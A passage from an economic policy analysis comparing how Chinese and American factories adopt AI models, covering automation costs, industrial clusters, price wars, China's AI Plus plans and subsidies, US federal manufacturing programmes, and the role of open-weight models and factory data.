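Building a model has become much cheaper. According to Luong, developers can adapt an open model for a particular use in days instead of months. Nvidia researchers estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less than frontier models when used in AI agents. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested also did some of the design work that Svanberg's engineering budget would have covered.

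Svanberg and colleagues' tests suggest that these reductions won't be enough for most companies. When they lowered one cost at a time, including cutting engineering costs to a fifth, the share worth automating rose from 23 percent to at most 33 percent. It rose to 49 percent in a "bare-bones" scenario, in which data and computing are free and a small team sets up the system for $165,000. This scenario is probably closer to what a factory would pay today if it had good records and a suitable open model. Maintenance still cost $122,840 a year, which adds up to more than three-quarters of the total over five years. Cheaper maintenance would therefore help more than further cuts in the cost of building models. This could happen, for example, if agents were able to monitor and retrain the models.

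*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, puts the share worth automating at only about 11 percent when each firm builds its own systems. The study reused the 2024 cost estimates for engineering, data and computing, so the low figure doesn't mean that AI has become more expensive. The method changed, and now lets a firm automate part of a task. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, so most of the 11 percent comes from systems that do part of the work and leave the rest to people.

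For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a part is sound or defective, Li and colleagues estimate that a small model can replace about 80 percent of the labour. With four times the data, five times the training time and a model 20 times larger, the share rises to 91 percent. A plant may therefore do better to buy the small model and keep an inspector for the doubtful parts.

Both studies count only savings on labour, so they are a poor guide to process manufacturing. Chu and colleagues reported a saving of 11 kilograms of coke per tonne of iron. For an illustrative furnace making 3 million tonnes of iron a year, with coke at $250 a tonne, that would be worth about $8 million a year. Even if the model caused only a tenth of that saving, the system in the example above would pay for itself within a year. Because the saving doesn't depend on wages, China's low wages are a disadvantage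 mainly in discrete manufacturing and matter much less in steel, cement and chemicals.

### Wages, shortages and volume in the two countries

American factory wages are several times Chinese ones, so replacing an hour of work saves more in the United States. A shortage of workers increases the saving, because an unfilled job can cost a plant the profit on products it couldn't make. *Changing Course in a Storm* (DiPippo, 2025) describes the opposite problem in China, where about 12.2 million people were due to graduate from higher education in 2025 while the number of new urban jobs was falling. Some Chinese factories may still struggle to hire, since graduates may not want jobs such as inspecting parts. The Chinese government expects AI to help with the effects of an ageing and shrinking population, but that gives an individual plant little reason to buy a model this year.

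American manufacturers were using 76.0 percent of their capacity in July 2026, 2.3 percentage points below the long-term average, according to *Manufacturing Output Rises as Regional Surveys Signal an Acceleration* (Green, 2026). A plant with idle machines gains little from a model that lets it produce more, unless the machines are idle because it can't find workers.

Whether a model pays for itself depends more on the output of each plant than on China's total output. A large Chinese plant can spread the cost of a model over many products, and exporters have been cutting prices to sell more. But China also has many small manufacturers. Industrial firms count as "above-scale" in official statistics if their annual revenue is at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. Manufacturers in this group take in about 1.85 million yuan per worker a year, according to the National Bureau of Statistics'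 *Profits of Industrial Enterprises above the Designated Size*, so a typical company at the threshold would have only about 11 employees. Few companies that small could justify a model of their own.

American evidence supports the emphasis on size and cost. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, analysed a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. Larger plants and those with more structured production management were more likely to use AI in 2021. The most common obstacles were cost and the lack of a suitable use. But plants that were already more productive were no more likely to use AI, which McElheran and colleagues take as a sign that many plants are not organised to use it. In the formula, a badly organised plant would have higher integration costs and lose more output during the change.

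### Can neighbouring factories share a model?

Sharing systems between firms is the most promising way around the problem of size. Li and colleagues estimate that if all the firms in an industry group shared one system for each task, the proportion worth automating would rise from 11 percent to 96.7 percent. China seems well placed for this because many of its small factories are in industrial clusters, which are towns or districts where hundreds of firms make similar products such as socks or lamps.

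If ten neighbouring small plants like those in the earlier example split the $250,000 bill for data and training, and sharing also cut the running cost to $10,000 each, an American plant would gain about $130,000 over five years. A Chinese plant would still lose about $98,000, because it would have to pay $150,000 to connect the model to its own machines. If all ten plants had the same machines and integration cost only $50,000 each, the Chinese plant would just break even. So a cluster helps most when its factories use similar equipment as well as being close together.

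The figure of 96.7 percent is best treated as a ceiling, because suppliers may also fail to win many factories as customers. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that any outside supplier could win more than a fraction of its market, partly because selling to many separate firms is expensive and companies may not want their data to leave the building. Chinese factories in a price war with their neighbours have especially good reason to keep production data secret. According to DiPippo, provincial governments also protect local companies, which could make it harder for a supplier from one province to sell in another.

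The price a supplier can charge is another problem. Luong says Chinese models are so cheap partly because Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. Low prices help the factory that buys a model, but leave the supplier with less money to visit plants, install cameras and return when something breaks. In the example, the small Chinese plant saves $32,000 a year before running costs, so no supplier could charge more than that for everything. This gives suppliers good reason to concentrate on large customers.

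Luong reports that a factory in Guangdong province saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year by improving its quality inspection with AI and high-definition cameras connected by 5G. Those savings would cover total costs of about $530,000 over five years at a 10 percent discount rate. Even Svanberg's bare-bones system costs about $720,000 over the same period, so the project makes sense only if engineering is much cheaper in Guangdong or the system brings other benefits.

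### New plants and old ones

As with electric motors, the cheapest time to install a new technology is when a company is building a factory. Engineers can put in sensors and cabling from the start, and there is no existing output to lose. China has an advantage because its manufacturers have expanded quickly. DiPippo describes factories adding capacity faster than Chinese consumers could absorb the output, with growth in bank loans to industry peaking at 32 percent a year in mid-2023. American manufacturing output in July 2026 was still slightly below its 2017 average, according to Green, which suggests that American companies have had less need for new production lines.

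This advantage may be shrinking. Growth in Chinese industrial lending had slowed to 11 percent by the second quarter of 2025. In July, manufacturing investment was slightly lower than a year earlier, the first such fall since the early months of the pandemic. New plants don't always have good instruments either. Chu and colleagues, for example, complain about the sensors on Chinese blast furnaces.

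Plants with digital records have already paid part of the cost of data. By December 2025, 89.6 percent of major Chinese industrial firms had carried out some digital upgrading, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). But a firm could presumably count as upgraded after connecting just one production line. The type of technology also matters. McElheran and colleagues found that AI use in American plants was associated with recent technology, such as cloud computing and predictive software, and not with older on-site computer systems. If the same is true in China, the 89.6 percent figure overstates how many firms are ready for AI.

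### Does a price war help or hinder adoption?

Chinese officials use "involution" to mean competition so intense that it destroys profits across an industry. Overcapacity often sets off a price war, but DiPippo distinguishes it from involution because companies can ruin one another's margins even when supply isn't far above demand. Chinese manufacturers' total profits fell by 30 percent between 2021 and June 2025.

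Profits have since recovered, but unevenly. Manufacturing profits rose by 17.5 percent in the first ten months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *2026年1—10月份全国规模以上工业企业利润增长16.0%* (2026). Electronics, where demand for AI computing doubled profits, contributed 9.7 percentage points of the 16 percent rise in industrial profits, Xinhua reported. The table combines these growth rates with profit margins calculated from the National Bureau of Statistics' figures.

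| Chinese industry | Profit as a share of revenue, January–July 2026 | Change in profit, January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel and other ferrous metals | 0.7% | −14.2% |
| Cement, glass and other non-metallic minerals | 1.6% | −46.7% |
| Textiles | 2.6% | +5.4% |
| Cars | 3.6% | −26.0% |
| Chemicals | 5.8% | +50.3% |
| Electronics | 6.4% | +100% |
| All manufacturing | 4.9% | +17.5% |

American manufacturers earned $213 billion from operations in the third quarter of 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report*. The bureau puts their sales at $2.05 trillion, so their margin was about 10 percent, roughly twice the Chinese figure. The comparison is approximate because the two countries define profit differently.

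One argument is that involution speeds up adoption by forcing companies to cut costs, because those that don't adopt the technology will lose orders to those that do. A weaker version of the argument relies on the effect on profit. A steelmaker with a margin of 0.7 percent would more than double its profit if it cut costs by 1 percent of revenue and kept its prices the same, while an American manufacturer with a margin of 10 percent would raise its profit by only a tenth. But both would save the same amount per dollar of sales, which is the figure the formula uses. In a price war the steelmaker would also struggle to keep the saving, because competitors with similar models would cut their prices until customers received most of the benefit.

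The car industry offers some support for this. Its profits fell by about a quarter in 2026, yet 94.4 percent of its major firms had upgraded digitally by the end of 2025, slightly more than in booming electronics. Price competition evidently didn't stop carmakers from making basic digital investments. But they may have paid for many of these in better years, and a digital upgrade doesn't necessarily involve AI.

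The opposing argument, that involution leaves companies with no money to invest, is convincing for small firms. Private industrial firms in China have an average margin of about 4 percent, so one with 20 million yuan in revenue would earn about $120,000 a year. The inspection model in the example costs about $400,000, more than three years of that firm's profit. For an American manufacturer with the same revenue and the average American margin, it would cost a little over one year's profit. Chinese industrial firms also wait an average of 72 days for customers to pay, which ties up cash they could otherwise invest.

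Larger firms can borrow, and recent experience suggests that low profits don't necessarily stop them from investing. DiPippo's figures show that Chinese manufacturing investment held up until mid-2025, although profits had been shrinking since 2021. He attributed the later fall to companies and banks responding to the government's campaign against involution. However, these figures cover all factories and equipment. A bank may be less willing to lend for an AI project, because it can't repossess and sell a custom-made model as it could a machine.

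Price wars also make the future less certain, which can discourage even companies that have enough money. If the large Chinese plant in the example could count on only two more years of production instead of five, its net gain would fall from about $560,000 to about $9,000. The large American plant would still gain about $1 million over the same two years because its yearly saving is much bigger.

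Involution therefore probably widens the gap between large and small Chinese manufacturers more than it changes the overall pace of adoption. The government's campaign could change this. DiPippo expects it to require mergers and bankruptcies. If the surviving firms concentrate production in fewer, larger plants, more of those plants will have enough volume to pay for a model.

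## How Chinese policy and American markets bring models to factories

A plant that can't justify paying for a model alone may still get one if someone else pays part of the cost, spreads it over many plants, or buys the first version and tolerates its faults. The Chinese government tries to arrange all three through a series of plans that runs from Beijing down to small suppliers. American manufacturers mostly buy models from software and equipment companies or build their own, and the federal programmes for smaller firms have little money and an uncertain future.

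### From Beijing to the provinces

On August 26, 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus opinions, which direct the rest of the government to spread AI through six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. American Affairs reports targets of 70 percent integration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. *The AI Plus initiative*, an analysis by the policy research firm Trivium China, attributes the urgency to an ageing population. People over 60 make up about 22 percent of the population now and should reach 32.5 percent by 2035, while the leadership wants growth to average at least 4.5 percent a year until then. Meeting that goal requires higher total factor productivity, and officials expect AI to supply some of it. Yet Trivium knows of no Chinese policy that sets a target for how much AI should add to growth.

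The AI Plus Manufacturing plan, published on January 7, 2026, sets numerical targets and gives each industry its own instructions. In cement, for example, MIIT wants models that adjust the mix of raw materials, control the kiln and predict the strength of the clinker. In shipbuilding, it wants AI used for cutting, welding and spraying.

Provinces and cities then write their own plans. The number of local policies with AI in the title rose from 2 in 2016 to 235 in 2024 and 584 in 2025, according to *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The table compares the national targets with those of the Jiangsu provincial government (*Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"*, 2026) and the Shanghai municipal government (*Shanghai unveils 'AI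 + Manufacturing' plan*, 2025).

| Target for 2027 | China | Jiangsu | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | 3–5 general-purpose models in deep use, plus industry models for every sector | More than 10 industry models | 10 industry models |
| Industrial agents | 1,000 | About 100 | – |
| Datasets | 100 | About 100 | – |
| Application scenarios | 500 | – | 100 |
| Model companies or plants | 1,000 benchmark firms | At least 100 benchmarks | About 10 demonstration factories |

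Jiangsu alone plans about as many high-quality datasets as the national target, so either the province defines "high-quality" more loosely or the national target is very easy to meet. American Affairs advises reading the national figures as a sign of Beijing's priorities, with the details left to local officials.

Local governments don't always wait for instructions. Shanghai announced its plan five days before the State Council issued the opinions, although Beijing had been promoting the AI Plus slogan since 2024. The city aims to upgrade 3,000 manufacturers with AI, and its plan includes a cloud platform where firms of any size can train models and a public collection of data for industries such as steel and shipbuilding. Jiangsu goes further in reaching ordinary firms, and intends to give every above-scale industrial firm in the province an assessment of where it could use AI by 2027.

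### Vouchers, servers and service providers

The best-documented subsidy is the compute voucher, through which a city pays part of a company's bill for renting computing time from a data centre. American Affairs reports that vouchers typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost and are worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Shanghai covers 80 percent of training fees. Beijing's city government refunds 40 percent of the cost of computing on Chinese-made hardware and 30 percent on foreign hardware, so its vouchers also support Chinese chipmakers. Hangzhou pays a developer 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry.

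Such vouchers mainly help companies that train models. They help a small factory much less, because computing is a small part of its costs. In the inspection example from the previous section, training cost $100,000. Even if all of that went on computing and the city paid 60 percent, the small Chinese plant would still lose about $410,000 over five years. The AI Plus Manufacturing plan also encourages "model vouchers", which would presumably help factories more by lowering the price of using a finished model.

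The plan's other instruments deal with costs that vouchers leave alone:

- **Preloaded servers**, known in China as all-in-one machines, come with a Chinese model already installed. A plant can run the model without sending its data outside. Somebody still has to connect it to the plant's machines and records.
- **Pilot bases** are sites for developing and testing AI applications before factories adopt them widely. Jiangsu is building two for manufacturing, in Nanjing and Suzhou.
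- **Service providers** fine-tune models, clean up data and handle security for factories that lack the staff. The plan wants telephone companies and the technology arms of state-owned firms to join in, and trade bodies to publish lists of the good ones.

Service providers matter most for the spread of AI, since engineering and maintenance were the largest costs in the estimates by Svanberg and colleagues. These providers are also the hardest to create by decree, because Chinese suppliers can charge so little. Boullenois and colleagues find that even state-owned companies are reluctant to pay for digital services, and Chinese AI developers have undercut foreign competitors by as much as 90 to 97 percent.

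### Four grades of smart factory

Since 2024 the government has also graded factories, partly to give other factories examples to follow. The November figures and the descriptions in the table come from Yicai Global's *China Expands List of Flagship Smart Factories in Industrial AI Drive* (2026), and the mid-year figures come from Xinhua's *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom* (2026).

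| Grade | What it means | Mid-2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Key processes collect digital data and are connected | Over 56,000 | Over 60,000 |
| Advanced | Departments share data and coordinate production, supply and sales | Over 9,000 | Over 13,000 |
| Excellence | Data connect the whole chain, and software optimises it systematically | Over 500 | Over 750 |
| Flagship | AI is part of daily operations, and the plant tries new ways of manufacturing | 15 | 49 |

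Only the flagship description mentions AI, so the count of 60,000 basic factories is better evidence of China's progress in digitisation than of its use of models. From the middle of the year, the number of advanced factories grew by more than 40 percent in under five months. That is too fast for that many plants to have transformed themselves, so much of the rise probably came from officials recognising work that plants had already done.

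The flagship grade brings factories expert technical guidance, help in finding resources and other public services. According to China Daily's *Policy to spur next-gen smart plants* (2026), the ministry is now drafting a policy that would also encourage the lower grades, basic and advanced, to use AI in research, production, operations and after-sales service. The policy would support the top two grades in designing new kinds of production system.

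### State-owned firms first, then their suppliers

The AI Plus Manufacturing plan asks leading companies and centrally controlled state-owned firms to adopt AI first. They have enough volume to spread the cost, and the government can tell state firms to buy. Boullenois and colleagues see this as part of a wider change in Chinese industrial policy, in which the state creates customers for a new technology as well as paying for its development. It did the same for electric cars with purchase incentives and charging stations.

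State demand for AI was already growing quickly before the opinions. In the first half of 2024, government bodies and state-owned firms issued hundreds of tenders for projects involving large models, worth more than 1.3 billion yuan (about $180 million). That was over twice the total for all of 2023, though it includes all public buyers, not just factories. Since January 2026, procurement rules have favoured domestic products, including software, which protects Chinese suppliers from foreign competition in this market.

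It was not clear that state-owned firms were ready for this role. In a 2022 survey cited by Trivium China, only 4.5 percent of their executives said that digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60 percent said it was at an early stage and confined to an isolated unit or process. Some of these firms, such as Baowu, have come much further since. But a company that buys a model because it was told to, before its data are in order, will have trouble using it.

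The next step is for smaller firms to copy the leaders. According to the ministry, the 34 factories that joined the flagship list in November 2026 had helped nearly 4,000 suppliers and customers with digital upgrading, or almost 120 each. This route can help a small supplier because a large carmaker can specify compatible equipment, share a model it has already paid for, and offer enough orders to justify the effort. The carmaker can also see whether the supplier's defect rate falls. The figure doesn't show how many of the 4,000 now use AI, since "digital and intelligent upgrading" could include something as basic as connecting an order system.

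### How American factories get models

American manufacturers can buy AI from companies they already deal with. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing and models through their cloud services, and business software companies add AI to programs for planning, purchasing and maintenance. Automation suppliers such as Rockwell Automation and Emerson make the controllers on the factory floor, so they can build a model into equipment that engineers already know. This should lower the cost of integration, but it also means that plants with old or mixed equipment are harder to serve.

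Some of these suppliers work in both countries. Xinhua reported that the German company Siemens showed more than 20 new products at Shanghai's industrial fair in October 2026 and had developed 13 of them in China. A model built into a machine can spread between the two countries through ordinary trade, which supports the forecast that both countries will follow the same path.

Large manufacturers also build models themselves, as the North American steelmaker in Chu and colleagues' survey did for its blast furnace. They can pay for a permanent team and keep what it learns. Small manufacturers depend on what vendors choose to sell, and vendors have good reason to serve offices first. Boullenois and colleagues note that service businesses bring in AI revenue fastest worldwide because they have plenty of data and standardised processes. One tool for writing sales emails can serve thousands of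 companies with little change, but a kiln model has to be adapted at every site. American developers could therefore concentrate on offices even if they were interested in factories.

Private demand has made the American AI software industry very large. In a ranking of the world's top 100 AI applications cited by Boullenois and colleagues, four Chinese companies together earned $447 million a year, about 1.2 percent of the $36.4 billion total. American companies earned most of the rest, so they have far more customer revenue to spend on new products, including industrial ones if they expect factories to pay for them.

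### Federal programmes in late 2026

American Affairs finds no American equivalent to the Chinese system. The United States has no national compute vouchers for AI start-ups, no counterpart to AI Plus, and no mechanism that makes states compete to carry out federal priorities. It does have two manufacturing programmes at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

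The Manufacturing Extension Partnership (MEP), which dates from 1988, supports centres around the country that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. Manufacturing USA is a network of institutes in which companies, universities and government agencies develop production technology together. Congress gave MEP $175 million and NIST's part of Manufacturing USA $37 million for the 2026 fiscal year (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Together that is about one dollar for every $4,000 of American manufacturers' operating profits, based on their profits in late 2025.

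MEP has spent the past year under threat of closure. The president requested no money for it in his 2026 budget, and NIST told centres that the programme did not fit the Commerce Secretary's priorities (IndustryWeek, *Trump Administration Plans to Defund MEPs Next Year, Ignoring Congress' Allocation*). Congress funded it anyway. In early July 2026, 13 centres were still waiting for NIST to renew their contracts (Putre, 2026, *13 Manufacturing Extension Partnerships in Funding Limbo*). Three weeks later NIST opened a competition to run 14 centres (NIST, 2026), and in September it awarded more than $30 million for centres in 11 states and Puerto Rico (NIST, 2026).

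The same dispute has begun again for 2027. The president's budget would abolish MEP (*President's 2027 Budget to Kill Manufacturing Extension Partnership*). The House bill would keep it at $175 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee's version (2026) was still a draft on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. A separate House bill would require the Commerce Department to keep running the programme as long as Congress funds it, and a Senate proposal would set a 30-day deadline for award decisions, according to a summary from Senator Schiff's office, *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026).

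MEP is still operating, but a centre that may lose its contract will struggle to hire engineers who understand AI. It also can't easily promise to help a factory in two years, when the model needs retraining.

Manufacturing USA is more secure and is turning towards AI. NIST has planned an AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute with up to $70 million over five years and at least as much from non-federal sources. In March 2026, Gates and Szakal listed it as still awaiting announcement. In August, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up research with AI, and will do part of its work through a centre for AI in manufacturing (NIST, 2026). Both efforts are closer to research than to getting a model running in a small machine shop.

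### Singer: the money will run out

In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Singer (2025) predicted that China would miss its AI Plus targets for lack of investors. He compared AI Plus with Internet Plus, the mid-2010s campaign to spread online services through the economy. In both campaigns, the central government announced goals and expected local governments and private investors to meet them, assuming that many projects would fail but enough would succeed.

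Internet Plus had plenty of private money behind it. China was gaining an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year, and its share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. AI Plus began during a funding slump. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025 from a year earlier, and the $4.7 billion raised in the second quarter was the lowest in a decade.

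Singer also argues that AI needs more patience from investors than the internet did. Mobile payments already worked when companies began to spread them, so companies could spend investors' money on finding users right away. An AI system may need months or years of development to work reliably in one hospital or factory. He expects most projects to stall before reaching that point unless investors are willing to wait. He doubts that the state can provide the missing funding, because growth is slowing and local governments are deep in debt.

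China's state funding for AI is considerable. American Affairs describes a national AI investment fund that started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and requires provinces to add their own money, a Bank of China plan for 1 trillion yuan in AI funding, and a $13 billion fund in Hangzhou. Most of this money is for the whole AI industry, including chips and data centres, and factories may receive little of it. Boullenois and colleagues agree with Singer that public finances are under strain, but they write that Beijing has responded by tightening its control of lending, investment funds and subsidies, and directing what remains towards its priorities. A shortage of money could therefore hurt other sectors before it hurts AI.

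A bigger weakness in the argument for manufacturing is that a steelworks doesn't need venture capital. Baowu can pay for a furnace model from its ordinary budget or by borrowing, and recover the cost through fuel savings. Venture capital matters more to the young companies that sell AI to factories. Small manufacturers rely on these companies most, so Singer's prediction is more convincing for them.

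His point about development time may also be weakening, since faster projects require less patience from investors. At the Shanghai fair, the robot maker JAKA said it had cut the time it takes to set up its system for a new task from 12 months to 57 days. This is a supplier's account of its own product, but it fits with Chen and colleagues' finding that AI agents can design a diagnostic model in two hours.

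### Ding: China invents better than it spreads

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University and the author of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, objects more generally that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at pioneering technologies than at spreading them through its economy. Trivium China quotes two of his reasons. A general-purpose technology has to reach small and medium-sized businesses in many industries, and he thinks market forces do this faster and more efficiently than central planning. He also argues that although China trains top AI researchers at its best universities, it lacks strong institutions for training the ordinary engineers who would have to install and adapt the technology.

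If Ding is right, China should have impressive flagship factories and little AI in the plants around them. The smart-factory figures are consistent with this, since 49 plants are in the top grade and tens of thousands are in the lowest. But any technology looks like this early on, even one that later spreads everywhere, so the better test will be whether the small suppliers catch up.

Trivium partly agrees with the argument and gives the weak digitisation of state-owned firms as another reason for doubt. It also notes that China has excellent telecommunications and that its people readily use digital platforms and payments. That should help AI spread quickly among consumers, but Trivium accepts that industry may take longer.

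American Affairs offers a stronger reply, though it doesn't address Ding directly. It describes a Chinese system in which provinces and cities try different policies and officials copy the ones that work, rather than one run by a single central plan. Compute vouchers, for example, spread to many cities, which now compete on how generous their vouchers are. This answers the claim that everything comes from the top, but it doesn't fully answer Ding's point about markets, because the competitors are officials seeking investment and promotion, while he is concerned with whether small businesses find the technology worth buying.

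China may also be able to correct the shortage of engineers. The AI Plus Manufacturing plan calls for courses that combine AI with manufacturing, and the State Council's opinions encourage industrial firms to attract specialists by offering them shares in the company. These measures take years to produce experienced staff. AI agents that do part of the engineers' work could reduce the shortage sooner in both countries.

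Ding's argument is about China's position relative to the United States, so American weaknesses matter too. McElheran and colleagues found that smaller American plants were less likely to use AI, and the administration wants to abolish the federal programme that sends advisers to such plants. An American advantage in diffusion would have to come from private suppliers, which have so far found offices easier to serve than factories.

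### When targets reward reporting

Governments can make adoption easier but also make adoption figures less trustworthy. According to American Affairs, Chinese officials win promotion through visible achievements in priority sectors during their time in a post. David's history of electrification suggests that a new technology may bring benefits only after years of reorganisation. An official can report a hundred newly installed agents the same year, but the results of helping factories change their layout may not appear until a successor has taken over.

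Jiangsu's plan shows how this could affect a factory. It calls for about 5,000 advanced factories to use AI in more than 20 percent of their application scenarios, and about 100 excellence-level factories to use it in more than 50 percent. A scenario is a type of use, such as inspecting quality or scheduling production. At least 10,000 factories are to assess themselves. In simplified form, the measure is:

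coverage = scenarios that use AI ÷ all the plant's scenarios

Suppose a cement plant has 20 scenarios and needs AI in five of them to exceed the 20 percent target. It could spend two years on a model that controls the kiln and saves a great deal of fuel, but that would count as only one scenario. Or it could quickly add chatbots for staff training, customer questions, document searches, sales reports and safety notices, and exceed the target without changing how it makes cement. Unless assessors also weigh the value of each use, the second plan looks better. A factory could also raise its score by merging scenarios that don't use AI.

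The national targets appear to depend heavily on definitions. Xinhua's *China adds 34 factories to flagship smart factory list* (2026) reports that the 34 new flagship factories have developed more than 1,000 industrial agents between them. The target for the whole country in 2027 is 1,000 "high-level" agents. Either these factories have already met it by themselves, a year early, or some of their agents fall short of that level. One of them, a transformer factory run by TBEA in Hunan province, has 35 agents and 69 AI models and reports using AI in 87 percent of its scenarios.

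The same factories use more than 300 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) a day, an average of about 9 million per factory. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, each factory's daily use would cost about $9. This suggests that their language-model agents are doing fairly light work, which the number of agents alone doesn't show. AI may still be important in these plants, since inspection and forecasting models may use no tokens.

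Reported benefits should be read with the same caution. The new flagship factories report an average rise in labour productivity of 34.4 percent, according to Global Times' *China unveils 34 new flagship enterprises to accelerate AI-driven transformation* (2026). But officials chose these plants because they looked successful, and many had probably bought new machinery along with the AI, so their average is a poor guide to what a typical plant could expect.

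Evidence from outside the grading system suggests that much of Chinese manufacturers' use of AI is for work other than production. Boullenois and colleagues cite a Chinese government research institute's finding that 74 percent of large language model adoption in manufacturing companies is in marketing, services and operations, although use in production is growing fast. This is close to the American pattern, even though Chinese plans emphasize the factory floor. The figure leaves out other kinds of model, so China could still be well ahead in inspection or process control.

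State promotion has put some models to use in factories. Baosteel and Nanjing Steel run models in production, and the first customers give suppliers the experience they need to improve. Chinese officials also know about the risk of waste. The State Council's opinions call for better evaluation of state investment in AI, and the manufacturing plan calls for a system to monitor how companies apply it. Most manufacturers pay at least part of the cost themselves, so they have a reason to want results.

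American companies face a similar but weaker temptation. Managers may buy AI to impress investors, and vendors may count every subscription as a success, but a manufacturer that has paid full price can cancel without disappointing a local official. In China, the number of factories that keep paying for a model after their vouchers run out would be more informative than the number of agents or scenarios.

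## Open-weight models and the data that factories generate

Subsidies for industrial AI will have a more lasting effect if the models in today's factories help to make better ones. Luong argues in *Two Loops* that they do, and that this favours China. The argument has five premises:

1. Open-weight models make it cheap to adapt AI to a particular task.
2. Small models are good enough for most factory work.
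3. Running models in factories produces data that developers can't find anywhere else.
4. The data improve the models, so more factories use them.
5. American controls on advanced chips hardly touch this cycle.

If all five are true, the country with the most factories should pull further ahead each year. In testimony to the same congressional commission, *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Staheli (2026) describes a similar loop but says only that AI in factories has "the potential to access" streams of sensor readings. The effect depends largely on who gets those readings.

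### Cheap models that anyone can download

Luong's main evidence that models are cheap to adapt is the number of derivatives, which are models made by modifying another model. At the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. By August 2026 it had 151,448, or 2.6 times as many as Meta's models had, and developers were adding about 200 a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba counts more than 300,000, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Part of the difference may be derivatives on other sites, such as China's ModelScope, which Hugging Face doesn't count.

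These numbers show that Qwen is popular with developers, but they are a poor measure of its use in factories. Luong's method counts compressed copies and merged models as well as fine-tuned ones. The total would include a copy of Qwen that a hobbyist shrank to fit on a laptop and uploaded, but not one that a textile mill trained on examples of its own flawed cloth and kept private.

The lower price of Chinese models makes little difference to a factory. In January 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although they scored the same on an index of capability. Developers have since replaced both, but American companies still gave price as one of their main reasons for choosing Chinese models in an investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published in November. China's newest flagship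 factories use an average of about 9 million tokens a day. At the January prices, a factory using that many would save about $12,000 a year by choosing Kimi over GPT-5.2. Maintenance alone cost ten times that amount in the cheapest system that Svanberg and colleagues considered.

Open weights help a factory because its engineers can fine-tune the model and run it on their own machines. Fine-tuning a small language model takes a few hours on an AI chip, according to NVIDIA's *How Small Language Models Are Key to Scalable Agentic AI*. At an illustrative $3 an hour, ten hours would cost $30. Nearly all the remaining cost is for labelled data and engineers' time, which open weights don't provide.

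American manufacturers can download the same weights. The House investigation found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to trace. The three companies it examined most closely were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, so it offers little direct evidence about factories. American companies also release open-weight models, including two from OpenAI in August 2025 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 in March 2026. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* says the strength of OpenAI's models suggests that the United States can compete in parts of this market, but that no one can overtake Qwen's overall adoption in 2026.

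Good evidence shows that open-weight models are cheap to adapt, but this alone doesn't give China an advantage. That could change if the weights became harder to get. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove. An American plant could keep running a model it had already downloaded, but it might lose access to later versions or come under pressure to replace the model.

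### Small models, and the large ones that design them

Luong bases the case for small models largely on a paper by Nvidia researchers, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). An AI agent typically uses its language model for a few narrow, repetitive jobs, such as turning a request into a command or filling in a form. A small model fine-tuned for those jobs can do them well enough, follows a required format more reliably, and costs 10 to 30 times less to run than a frontier model. The agent then needs a large model only for occasional difficult reasoning.

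Peter Belcak, who presented the work in Arize's *NVIDIA's Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, calls it a position piece that brings together evidence the team already had. The work is also about language models, whereas Luong extends its conclusion to tasks such as inspecting products on a production line. Li and colleagues' estimates for simple inspection tasks support that extension, as does the small program that tracked a milling cutter's wear in Chen and colleagues' test.

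But an AI agent running on a large model had designed that program, and models small enough to run inside a plant were much worse at such design work. Belcak also recommends using a large model to work out how to do a task, then handing the repetitive parts to small ones. So factories that run small models can still benefit from the best large ones, which weakens Luong's suggestion that American strength in frontier models may matter little in manufacturing. Still, American factories don't get a big advantage from this, since the best Chinese models did nearly as well.

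Companies already seem to be combining frontier and open-weight models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that use frontier models for complex work, cheap open-weight models for routine tasks, and their own computers for anything involving trade secrets. A chemical company might use a frontier model to plan a maintenance programme, a fine-tuned Qwen to answer technicians' questions, and a small on-site model to monitor the reactor.

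### Where the data go

The research group Epoch AI estimates that leading American developers may run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. A web page can explain how blast furnaces work, but it won't record how a particular furnace responded to more coal on a given day. China has more places to collect such records. It had about 2.03 million factory robots in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to figures cited by CSIS.

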